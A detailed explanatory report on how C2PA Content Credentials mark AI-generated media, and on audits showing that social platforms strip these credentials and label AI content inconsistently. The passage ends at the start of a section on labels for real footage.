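# Do social media platforms preserve and display AI content credentials?

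## What a platform can do with a Content Credential

Content Credentials are signed records of the origin and later changes of an image, video, audio recording or document. They travel with the file and can record, among other things, that an AI model generated it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes the technical standard, and people use "C2PA" for both the body and the standard. On social media, viewers depend on the platform to pass the record along. Platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, which breaks the link between the record and the file. The link stays broken unless the platform deliberately makes a new one.

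Six organisations founded C2PA in February 2021: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that works on verified photo capture. It combined the technical work of two older projects. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative aimed to let creators claim authorship and let everyone else look up a picture's history. Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, grew out of the news industry's trouble with disinformation. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) promised platforms "a method to preserve and read" content with provenance, though preserving and reading are separate tasks.

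Twitter joined that May, C2PA announced. By September 2024 the steering committee included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Sony, but Twitter was not on C2PA's list (C2PA, 2024). TikTok joined the committee in July 2026. Some of these companies both build AI generators and run the feeds where the output appears. Adoption is still voluntary, so a company's membership doesn't show how its apps treat a file.

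### What is in the record

The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into three components. Assertions are statements about the file, the claim is a structure that gathers the assertions together, and the claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

A standard manifest must have at least two of the twenty standard kinds of assertion. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to one particular file. For a video made from a text prompt, the expected entry in C2PA's implementation guidance is a "created" action whose digital source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". That value comes from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Software can also write an IPTC value into a file as ordinary metadata, outside any manifest, but then it is unsigned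 and anyone can edit it.

The signature comes with an X.509 certificate, the same kind that secures websites, which identifies the signer. A validator (software that checks manifests) tests whether the certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list. C2PA intends its own list for certificates issued to hardware and software. So the signer of an AI video would normally be the company's generator, and the manifest need not name the person who typed the prompt.

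A valid signature on a Content Credential shows who made its statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. A viewer who doesn't trust the signer therefore learns very little from it.

### The hash check

A hash function $H$ turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that changing even one bit of the data gives, for practical purposes, a different string. C2PA recommends the function SHA-256. Let $F$ be the bytes of the file and $E$ the exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the signer declares to be outside the check. When the generator signs the file, it computes

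$$h = H(F \setminus E)$$

and stores $h$ in the hard binding, along with a description of $E$. Later, a validator receives some file $F'$, skips the same range, and computes $h' = H(F' \setminus E)$. If $h' = h$, the manifest belongs to this file and the covered bytes have not changed.

The exclusion range exists because the manifest, which holds the hash, usually sits inside the file, so a hash over the whole file would have to cover itself. In one example in C2PA's specification, the range starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes, so the validator hashes everything before byte 9,960 and everything from byte 14,173 on. An MP4 file consists of labelled boxes, and the signer lists boxes to skip instead of byte positions. For long videos, the signer can also hash pieces separately, so that a player can check one piece without first downloading the rest.

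A forger who changes the picture can't just write in a new $h$, because the signature covers the claim, and the claim contains a hash of the assertion that holds $h$. Changing $h$ changes that hash and therefore the claim, which breaks the signature, and only the holder of the signer's private key can make a new one. The file hash doesn't protect bytes inside $E$. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the standard for this and several other weaknesses.

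When the two hashes differ, the specification requires the validator to reject the manifest. Someone may have edited the file, or the validator may have found the wrong manifest, but the validator cannot distinguish between these cases.

### One video, from generator to feed

Suppose someone makes a clip with an AI video generator that supports the standard. The generator writes the "created" action, computes $h$ over the finished file, signs, and embeds the manifest. The user downloads the clip and uploads it to a social platform. When the platform receives the file, the credential is intact and any validator would accept it.

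The platform then produces several versions of the clip at different resolutions and bit rates, so that a phone on a slow connection can play it. C2PA calls each version a rendition, and it classes re-encoding and scaling as non-editorial because they don't change the meaning of the content. A viewer would probably not notice the difference, but the encoder writes a new sequence of bytes, $R$, so $H(R \setminus E)$ will not equal $h$.

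The platform could copy the old manifest into $R$ anyway. The signature would still verify because the claim is unchanged, but the hash comparison would fail. Software that follows the specification should not display information from an invalid manifest. If it does, it must add a warning and must not attribute the information to the signer. A platform that copies manifests this way therefore makes an honestly labelled AI video look tampered with.

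Stripping produces a new file with no manifest. C2PA's guidance describes this as common on social platforms that show renditions without adding manifests that declare the changes. It can be unintentional, because an encoder built before the standard existed wasn't designed to carry the manifest over.

### Signing again

The C2PA standard lets a platform carry a credential through re-encoding. Before re-encoding the uploaded file, the platform's software finds the manifest, recomputes the hash, and checks the signature and certificate. It then encodes the renditions and builds a new manifest for each one, with a hash of the new bytes and an action describing the change. The new manifest cites the uploaded file as a "parent" ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file from which the current one derives. The platform also includes the generator's manifest and the results of the upload check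 in the new file, and signs the new claim with its own certificate.

A viewer who opens the resized file's Content Credential sees the platform's statement that it took in and resized the file, and below it the generator's signed statement that an AI model created the file.

A later validator can still verify the generator's signature, but it can't recheck the generator's hash, because it no longer has the file that hash was computed from. Under the specification, hard bindings "cannot be validated for ingredients". The viewer therefore relies on the platform to have confirmed that the generator's manifest matched the file it received. A dishonest or badly built platform could attach a genuine manifest to the wrong video.

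C2PA's guidance describes creating a manifest as "not a lightweight operation", since it involves signing and sometimes calls to online services, and recommends doing it as rarely as possible. Each rendition has its own bytes and so needs its own hash. This takes real engineering work for a platform that handles very large numbers of uploads, but it doesn't require new technology.

The standard lets a web server send a header with the file that points to a manifest stored elsewhere. This saves space, but the platform still has to make sure the manifest matches the bytes the viewer receives.

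### Finding a lost record again

The other approach is to expect the manifest to be lost and provide a way to recover it. This relies on what C2PA calls a soft binding, which identifies the picture or sound, whereas a hard binding identifies the exact bytes. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. An invisible watermark is a machine-readable signal in the pixels or sound that can carry an identifier. A fingerprint is a value computed from the content, and near-identical copies give the same or similar values.

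With a watermark, recovery goes roughly like this:

- Before publication, the generator embeds an identifier in the video, records the watermark in the manifest, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
- The platform re-encodes the video and the embedded manifest disappears. The watermark, if it is robust enough, survives.
- Someone's software extracts the identifier, queries the repository, and gets the original manifest back.

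That "someone" may be the platform or another party. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a reader uses a browser plug-in to send a news photo to a lookup service, and the platform does nothing. In another, a hypothetical broadcaster loses a manifest partway through its production line, recovers it using a watermark, and signs a new manifest that includes the old one as an ingredient. A platform could do the same after encoding.

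Recovering a manifest gives a weaker link than the hash check, because the hash in the recovered manifest still won't match the rendition. Somebody could also copy a watermark from one image onto another. To guard against this, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the file. Two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, by accident or through an attack, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match found by fingerprint. It also forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

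Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied all three techniques in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. They found the combination of a signed manifest and a watermark promising, at least when the manifest was created and signed in a secure environment. They judged that fingerprinting could not give high-confidence results and would be expensive to scale, but saw a use for it in manual forensic work.

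The manifest can't be recovered if the generator never embedded a watermark and nobody deposited the manifest. No central repository exists, so the searching software also has to work out which watermark to look for and which service to query.

### Four separate acts

"Supporting Content Credentials" can mean any of four things, and a platform can do some of them and skip the rest.

- Reading the credential means that the platform's software finds the manifest in an upload and extracts its contents. Careful reading includes validation.
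- Adding an AI label means that the platform puts its own notice on the post, such as "AI-generated". The notice belongs to the platform, whatever prompted it.
- Preserving the manifest means that a valid manifest stays attached to the copy that users see or download, or that users can retrieve it from that copy.
- Displaying the credential means that a user can open it and see who signed it and what it contains.

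A platform can read a Content Credential and label the post without preserving or displaying the credential. When the AI clip is uploaded, the platform reads the manifest, finds "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", sets a flag in its database, and labels the post. Then the encoder discards the manifest. Viewers learn that the clip is AI-made, but they can't see which company's generator signed it. If someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read.

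A platform can also label an item without a credential. The uploader may tick a box, or the platform may detect a watermark that flags AI output but doesn't point to a manifest. Label counts are therefore hard to interpret. According to C2PA (2026), TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated through a mix of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. C2PA did not break the figure down by method, and even a full breakdown would not show how many items still had their manifests attached afterwards.

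A platform can preserve a credential without displaying it. If it serves the original file unchanged, the manifest stays valid even if the platform never reads it, and a user who downloads the file can check it with separate software, though few will think to. A platform can also copy the signer's name and the listed actions into its own database at upload, show them in a panel beside the post, and serve a file with the manifest removed. The user can then inspect the credential on that site but can't take it elsewhere or verify it independently.

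A platform that reads a manifest doesn't always add an AI label, and it shouldn't, because cameras sign manifests too. A manifest from an ordinary photograph is a reason to leave the label off.

Young and colleagues recommend that platforms validate and display manifests by default. They separately recommend that users be able to download the complete manifest or explore it in other tools.

### What a missing credential proves

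A missing credential doesn't show whether a file is AI-made. The standard is opt-in, so many generators and cameras never sign anything. A person who wants to hide a video's origin can remove the manifest or record the screen. A platform may also have stripped the manifest from a file uploaded in good faith, as with the clip.

If a platform strips every manifest, AI videos and phone videos all reach the feed without a credential, so a missing credential gives viewers no evidence about whether a video is AI-made. If a platform preserved manifests and nearly all generators signed their output, a missing credential might be weak evidence that a file was not AI-made. It wouldn't be proof, because credentials are easy to remove.

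People could also make the opposite mistake and distrust anything without a credential. Young and colleagues worry that as credentials spread, the public may discredit authentic footage that has none, including footage from people whose devices cannot sign it. A missing AI label calls for the same caution, because a platform can label content only when it has some signal that AI was used.

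## The case that platforms break the chain

Critics say that social media companies remove Content Credentials from uploads, leave much AI content unlabelled, and could fix both problems if they prioritized them. Upload tests from 2025 and 2026 support the first two claims well. The third is harder to check from outside the companies, partly because some failures begin before a platform receives the file.

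### What happens to the credential

The simplest test is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 the newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential. The credential named Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The newspaper then posted the clip with default settings to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

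All eight platforms removed the credential, and none gave users another way to open it. Only YouTube added a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which didn't mention AI and appeared in the video's description, where viewers see it only if they click through.

A test like this can't show whether a platform read the manifest before discarding it. YouTube presumably picked up some signal, and the other seven may have read the manifest and shown nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a driving force behind C2PA, told Indicator, which investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users".

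A test of one clip can't establish a failure rate, but it is better evidence about stripping than about labelling. A platform probably sends most videos through the same processing, so an encoder that drops the manifest from one Sora clip will probably drop it from the next. Whether a label appears depends on more factors, including which generator made the file. The test also covered only video, whereas Meta and Pinterest had promised to use the standard for labelling images.

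Eleven months later, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found similar results, with some exceptions. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, they tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with 17 images and videos from ten AI tools. They checked each file for marks, posted it publicly from an empty account, waited 24 hours, and downloaded the posted copy where the platform allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone. The marks that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools check for did survive, as one would expect of invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID.

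TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as C2PA data. Some YouTube downloads also had C2PA data, but the researchers downloaded those copies from the creator's side of the site, so an ordinary viewer may not get that data. TikTok's label could help the next platform recognise the clip as AI-made, but it doesn't replace the generator's own signed statement.

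### How often a label appears

Indicator has run two larger audits of how often platforms label AI content. In one, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

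For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn.

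In the September 2026 test, Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 36 of 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube, where they uploaded only the videos. Some of the rise since March could come from the wider choice of generators. But if you count only the files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled all five, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. So Instagram seems to have changed, though five files from one account are weak evidence.

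These counts don't measure preservation, and they come from files more or less fresh from the generator. In an ordinary feed, many AI videos have passed through editing apps or other platforms first, and labelling depends heavily on the people who post them. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Kuipers (2025) collected 12,315 videos with AI-related hashtags, about half from TikTok and half from YouTube Shorts. On TikTok, 35.3% had a label from the creator and only 1.5% had one from TikTok itself. On YouTube, 51.9% had a label, but YouTube doesn't reveal who applied it. Fewer than 1% of those labels appeared in the video player, and the rest were in the expanded description.

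Kuipers then checked 308 videos per platform, half of them labelled, against the platform's own rules. On TikTok, 151 of the 154 labels were appropriate, but 74 of the 154 unlabelled videos should have had one. YouTube mostly made the opposite error. Of its 154 labelled videos, 105 didn't need a label, almost always because they were clearly unrealistic and therefore exempt under YouTube's rules. Kuipers calculates that 67% of the TikTok videos that needed a label had one. That figure is too high because unlabelled videos made up 63% of the full collection but only half the sample. Weighting for this lowers it to about 54%.

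Labels were even rarer on the posts where a viewer might most want one. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "disaster" and "politician" and had experts examine 400 of the resulting posts. They identified 43 deepfakes (realistic synthetic content that could pass as authentic) and found AI labels on 14. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a far lower rate for advertising, but the count comes from Resemble AI, which sells detection software, and its accuracy depends on the company's flags.

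Studies of existing posts cannot show that a platform ignored a credential, because nobody knows which files still had one when they were uploaded. The upload tests are better for that purpose. The table sorts the main results by the four acts. No study directly measured whether platforms read credentials, and most of the evidence concerns labels.

| Test | Reading | AI label | Preservation | Display |
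|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuipers, 2025: 12,315 existing videos, 2 platforms | Not measured | TikTok 36.9% (1.5% by TikTok itself); YouTube 51.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| The Washington Post, October 2025: 1 video, 8 platforms | Not measured | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Indicator, autumn 2025: 516 posts, 5 platforms | Not measured | 169 of 516 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Indicator, March 2026: over 200 items, 5 platforms | Only inferred from labels | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about half; TikTok about a third; Instagram 15 of 105 | Not measured | Not measured |
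| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026: 17 files, 4 platforms | Not measured | 36 of 59 | Most original marks gone; TikTok adds its own | Not measured |

### Marks that one company writes and another doesn't read

The March 2026 results look less erratic when sorted by generator, as IPTC did in a commentary on the audit. OpenAI and Google both label files as AI-made with IPTC's Digital Source Type value inside a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta AI writes the same value as ordinary photo metadata, outside any manifest. A platform that checks for only one kind of mark will miss the others.

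LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests and Meta's plain metadata, but not Google's more complex manifests. Each platform therefore handled two of the three generators, which would give a score of 67% if Indicator used the three about equally, so the failures do not seem to have been random.

IPTC inferred what metadata the platforms read by looking at what they labelled. Pinterest's help pages, quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), support part of this inference. According to those pages, Pinterest analyses IPTC metadata and also runs classifiers to catch AI images without obvious markers.

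Instagram apparently read the plain IPTC value but not C2PA, so it would have missed every image from Google and OpenAI. That can't fully explain its score. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, Instagram labelled at most 15 of about 35 images made by its parent company's tool.

IPTC advises every generator to write both marks. This would help, but the September test suggests that platforms still read valid manifests inconsistently. The public Verify tool could read a Content Credential in 38 of the 59 uploads, and the platforms labelled 28 of those 38. TikTok labelled both Gemini files but neither OpenAI file. YouTube recognised all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the OpenAI video in September. It did label a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, perhaps because YouTube now also has an internal detection system.

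### Marks that never arrive

A platform can't read a mark that the generator never added. Indicator found no Content Credentials on files from meta.ai in March. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a credential. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a Sora 2 user reports that the Verify tool found no C2PA data in downloaded videos, even those with the visible watermark. But the Post did find a credential in its clip. Either OpenAI added credentials inconsistently, or the user's files lost theirs before the user checked them.

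Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that just saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata that many services rely on, as did cropping it. In the March audit, the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared. Ordinary users save, crop and re-upload files all the time, so a good deal of AI content probably reaches platforms without metadata, even when nobody is trying to hide its origin.

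Files that had no machine-readable mark to begin with account for a small share of the missed labels in the September test. Fifteen of the 17 files had a mark when the researchers checked them. The two without one, both from Luma, produced 5 of the 23 missed labels, and the other 18 involved files that started out with some mark. The share from unmarked files is probably higher in everyday use, but no study has measured it.

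### Are the platforms unwilling?

Critics who say platforms lack the will to label AI content argue that this part of the problem should be easy. Reading a mark that a well-known generator has put in a file is much easier than spotting an unmarked fake, which is hard, and Google, Meta and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) help run the body that writes the standard. If these companies still miss marked files long after promising to label them, the critics conclude, the obstacle must be their priorities.

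The experts Indicator quoted made this point with varying force. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, said after the first audit that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said after the second that the companies have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and "simply need the will to prioritize it". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went furthest, saying the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". But he also said that platforms seem "either unwilling or unable" to coordinate, which leaves open whether they are choosing not to.

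Mismatched formats are a real technical cause, and one platform can't make every generator write the same mark. But LinkedIn could read Google's manifests and Pinterest could read Meta's plain metadata, so by March platforms had already solved each half of the problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues likewise argue that their recommendations, which include detecting standard marks more reliably and retaining them after upload, are within the state of the art because other platforms already do these things. A very large company can choose to fund the work of reading one more format.

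The critics' best evidence about labelling is Google's and Meta's failures to label output from their own AI tools, because a company that owns both the generator and the feed can't blame poor coordination with other companies. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, expressed concern in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* at reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to content from its own AI tools. The Board was relying on those reports, so this isn't independent confirmation.

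The Board's case adds an account of how Meta applied its labels, which the audits couldn't provide. An AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa was posted to Facebook during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. It drew more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but it never got a label. According to the Board, a video could get Meta's standard AI label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the video to the content policy team. The missing label on the Post's clip on Facebook and Instagram therefore looks like the expected result of Meta's system, not a malfunction. By September, Instagram was labelling six of the eight AI videos that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. Automatic labels for video were evidently feasible, which supports Quinn but is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta never intended to introduce them.

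The rival explanations are much weaker for the removal of credentials. Missing marks, mismatched formats and careless saving can all explain why a label fails to appear, but not why a credential that The Washington Post had confirmed was in the file was gone from all eight posts. Platforms removed it, probably as a side effect of re-encoding. A company might decline to pay for re-signing without being hostile to labels, but that would still be a decision about priorities.

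The companies have said little that would settle the matter. A Google spokesperson told the Post that "adoption will take time". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok, speaking to Indicator on background, didn't dispute the results of the first audit and called labelling a work in progress. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies and researchers together, asked companies with genuine technical obstacles to specify them so that others could help. The evidence so far supports Farid's modest claim about priorities well, at least for preservation, but Harris's claim about bad faith would need evidence from inside the companies.

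## The case that platforms are delivering, gradually

Platforms defend their record mainly by pointing to AI labels. Since 2024, several have introduced labels, made them easier to see, or started applying them automatically. They argue that the work takes time, that viewers need a plain notice more than a technical record, and that basing labels directly on a file's metadata mislabels ordinary photographs as AI. Each argument has some merit. But nearly all their announcements concern reading credentials and labelling posts, and they have promised much less about preserving credentials or letting users open them.

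### TikTok

In May 2024 TikTok became the first social media company to agree to automatically label uploads that carried Content Credentials, Goldman reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials* (2024). TikTok had required creators to label realistic AI content for about a year, but Goldman found it unclear how well the company enforced that rule. Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, promised that in the coming months, content users created on TikTok and then downloaded would "also have Content Credentials embedded".

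The first promise was slow to show results. In autumn 2025, Indicator still found TikTok labels only on videos made with TikTok's own AI tool. By September 2026, TikTok labelled more than half of the files in a test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

TikTok seems to have kept the second promise. The same researchers found C2PA data with TikTok's own AI label in the copies they downloaded. Presser was talking about content created on TikTok, while the researchers uploaded finished files, but a system that can sign uploads can presumably also sign content created on the platform. TikTok doesn't keep the generator's manifest, though Presser never promised that it would.

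TikTok is the best example for the argument that adoption takes time. It announced a specific feature for the "coming months", and independent researchers later found it working, though the rollout may have taken more than two years. The argument is weaker for features that no company has announced, such as preserving the generator's manifest when re-encoding a file.

In July 2026, TikTok announced its seat on the C2PA steering committee, an in-app guide to recognising AI content, and tests of new tools for finding accounts that spread AI spam about politics, finance and health (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). The seat gives TikTok a say in the standard but doesn't oblige it to preserve content credentials.

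### YouTube

*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) describes two changes YouTube made to its AI labels that year. YouTube moved the label for realistic AI content from the expanded description to directly below long videos and on top of Shorts. This fixes a weakness, since Kuipers had found that fewer than 1% of YouTube's labels appeared in the player. In May, YouTube also began to label videos automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed.

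A creator who thinks YouTube's detector has labeled a video wrongly can usually change the label. The label is permanent, though, if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or if its Content Credentials (C2PA metadata) show that AI generated the whole thing.

This covers reading and labelling, but YouTube announced no way for viewers to open the credential. Its stated aim was to give them the context they need "at a glance", which is sensible for Shorts, where hardly anyone will stop to study a credential. But without it, journalists and other outsiders can't check whether a label came from a signed manifest, a detector or a box the creator ticked, even though YouTube trusts these to very different degrees.

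The permanent label also depends on YouTube detecting the manifest. In September 2026, YouTube did not label the OpenAI video in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test.

### LinkedIn, Pinterest and X

LinkedIn has gone furthest in displaying credentials. In May 2024 it began putting a small "Cr" icon, the symbol for Content Credentials, on images and videos that carry them. Users who click it can see who issued the credential and whether AI made all or part of the file. But they see LinkedIn's copy of these details, which they can't verify with other software if LinkedIn has stripped the manifest. The Post's clip got no icon in October 2025, but by March 2026 LinkedIn recognised every file from OpenAI and Google in Indicator's audit, so the system seems to work for fresh files from those two companies.

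The case for plain labels is strongest here, because a newcomer can't tell from the "Cr" icon whether AI was involved. But LinkedIn could print "AI-generated" next to the icon and still let users inspect the record in the panel behind it. The added label would take up only a little screen space.

Pinterest introduced an "AI modified" label for images in 2025 and bases it on both metadata and its own classifiers. The wording is imprecise because the label also covers images generated entirely by AI.

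X is still testing its expanded labels. In November 2026 Michael O'Herlihy, the company's head of brand safety, showed examples at an industry conference (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). The new labels would explain why X's automated system flagged a post and how the creator had used AI. X hopes creators will dispute mistakes in more detail, which would give it data for training the system. These explanations would answer part of the complaint about unverifiable labels, but they would still be X's own account of its decision. Hutchinson describes automated detection and doesn't mention Content Credentials. X already labelled some of the files in the September test, so the new labels would build on labelling that partly works.

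### Meta and "Made with AI"

Meta's labels originated with a clip of President Biden that someone had looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. In February 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company began adding "Made with AI" labels in May 2024 to content whose uploader disclosed AI use and to images in which it detected industry-standard signals.

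Photographers soon found the "Made with AI" label on real photographs. One found it on a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul after using Photoshop to remove a speck of dust, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024). PetaPixel then took a file edited with Generative Fill, Photoshop's tool for replacing part of a picture with AI output, pasted the image into a new document and saved it again. Instagram didn't flag the copy. The picture was the same, so Instagram was evidently reacting to the metadata.

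Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, confirmed that the "Made with AI" label was based on metadata. "It's just the metadata on the image," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*. He explained that people were doing harmless things in Photoshop that technically used AI, and Instagram was applying the label because of the mark in the file.

Mosseri's explanation is the strongest support for the claim that raw metadata mislabels ordinary edits. But Instagram reduced the metadata to an inaccurate three-word label instead of showing it to viewers. The metadata correctly recorded that an AI tool had touched the photo, and the IPTC vocabulary has separate values for media that AI generated outright and for composites that include AI-made elements. If viewers had been able to open the credential, they could have seen a Photoshop edit, though they might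 not have learned how much of the picture it changed. One of the users TechRadar quoted wanted an "edited with AI" label, which has the same problem.

Meta first changed the label's wording, from "Made with AI" to "AI info", in July 2024 (PetaPixel, *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash*, 2024). In a case study for the Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta explained that labels on content with minor AI edits had surprised many creators. Photographers weren't satisfied, because the same photos still got a label.

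The second change dealt with that. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move the label into the post's menu when AI had only edited the content, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*. Fully generated content would keep the visible label, and Meta would tell users whether the label was based on industry signals or the uploader's disclosure. Viewers would learn the kind of evidence behind the label, which is a small part of what a credential would show, but not who signed the credential.

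Meta still described this arrangement on a help page in spring 2026. By then it could require uploaders to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not still images. Meta also acknowledged that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. It had a stronger "High Risk AI" label for the most deceptive posts, and the Oversight Board found that Meta should have applied it to the Haifa video.

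Meta's account of what metadata it reads is harder to confirm. At the launch it planned to use both C2PA and IPTC metadata, according to heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. Social Media Today reported that Meta has also told advertisers it uses C2PA to identify ads made with other companies' AI tools. But two years after the launch, IPTC concluded from the March 2026 audit that Instagram was apparently reading only the plain IPTC value on ordinary posts, and not C2PA.

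### How many people saw Meta's labels

Meta's strongest numbers come from *Labeling AI Content*, where Meta counted "AI info" labels on organic content (posts that aren't ads) from 1 to 29 October 2024. A "view" means the label appeared on a user's screen, and an "action" means the user did something with it, such as clicking to learn more. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| App | Labelled items seen | Label views | Label actions | Actions per 100,000 views |
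|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 360 million | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 7 |
| Instagram | Over 330 million | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 6 |
| Threads | Over 730,000 | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 320 |

At that scale, the labels are more than a token effort. The low click rate also supports the companies' view of what users want. If only about 6 in 100,000 views of a short, friendly notice lead to a click, very few people would open a panel of signatures and certificates.

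Still, 60 million actions in a month is a lot of interest in absolute terms. A credential can also be useful even if few people open it, because a fact-checker who does can tell others what it contains.

The counts don't show how well the labels work. Meta didn't estimate how much AI content went unlabelled or how many labelled posts were AI-made, and it didn't separate labels based on metadata from those based on disclosure. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because, without the original credentials, they would have no signed record to compare Instagram's labels with. Meta also warned that its method was still changing and that the figures might leave out some AI-edited content.

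### Wrong labels again

The photographers' complaint returned in September 2026, when users reported over several weeks that Instagram had put its label, which now read "AI Content", on images they hadn't made or edited with generative AI, according to AInauten's *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. One trigger was the background remover in Canva, a design tool, as gen-ai.news also reported in *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). Meanwhile, AI-generated images were appearing without a label. These are user complaints, so they don't give an error rate.

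The cause matters for the platforms' defence, but gen-ai.news considered two explanations and couldn't tell which was right. Canva may have written an AI mark into the files, which would repeat the Photoshop problem even though Meta had two years' warning of it. Or Meta's own detector may have misfired, in which case metadata wasn't to blame. Displaying the file's credential might have settled the question, because anyone could then have looked for the mark.

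Around the same time, Instagram did far better in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test than in earlier audits. Meta may have made its system more sensitive, catching more AI content but also raising more false alarms. The upload tests can't confirm this. They used only AI-made files, so a platform that labelled every post as AI would get a perfect score.

### The rules of December 2026

Meta's labelling policy for AI accounts became stricter in 2026. It began with an optional "AI creator" label, which Engadget described in *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*. At the end of August, Meta said it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts weren't clearly labelled, though not other low-quality AI content, as Bell reported in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026).

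On 2 December it extended the penalties to realistic AI content in general. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) gives the details:

- Creators on Instagram and Facebook must now label photorealistic AI images as well as realistic video and audio. The test is whether viewers could reasonably mistake the content for a real image, video or recording. Clearly stylised work and minimal AI edits are exempt.
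- If Meta detects realistic AI content without the required label, it can keep the post out of Explore, Reels suggestions and Feed recommendations, so that perhaps only existing followers see it. Accounts with several infractions may lose recommendations altogether.
- Creators can restore a post by adding the label, or ask for a review. Meta may also warn them before they publish that it has found signs of AI.

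The exemption for minimal edits shows that Meta learned something from the Photoshop dispute. Meta also acknowledged that it can't label all AI content, and Hutchinson, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026), quotes Instagram as saying "our systems may not always get this right". Harrison Dupré, in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), doubts that Meta will enforce the rules well, because it has already failed to remove so much harmful AI video. No upload test has yet measured the rules' effect.

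The penalty applies only when Meta detects the content, so someone who wants to pass off an AI image as real now has more reason to remove its metadata first, which a screenshot will do. The warning before publication helps honest creators who forgot the label, but a dishonest creator can also learn from it that the file still contains something Meta can detect. Meta tries to encourage honesty by promising that the label itself won't reduce recommendations. Viewers may still be less willing to share a labelled post, as Hutchinson suggested about X's labels.

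The new rules also rely more on disclosure by the uploader, which does nothing to preserve the credential in the file.

### Labels for real footage

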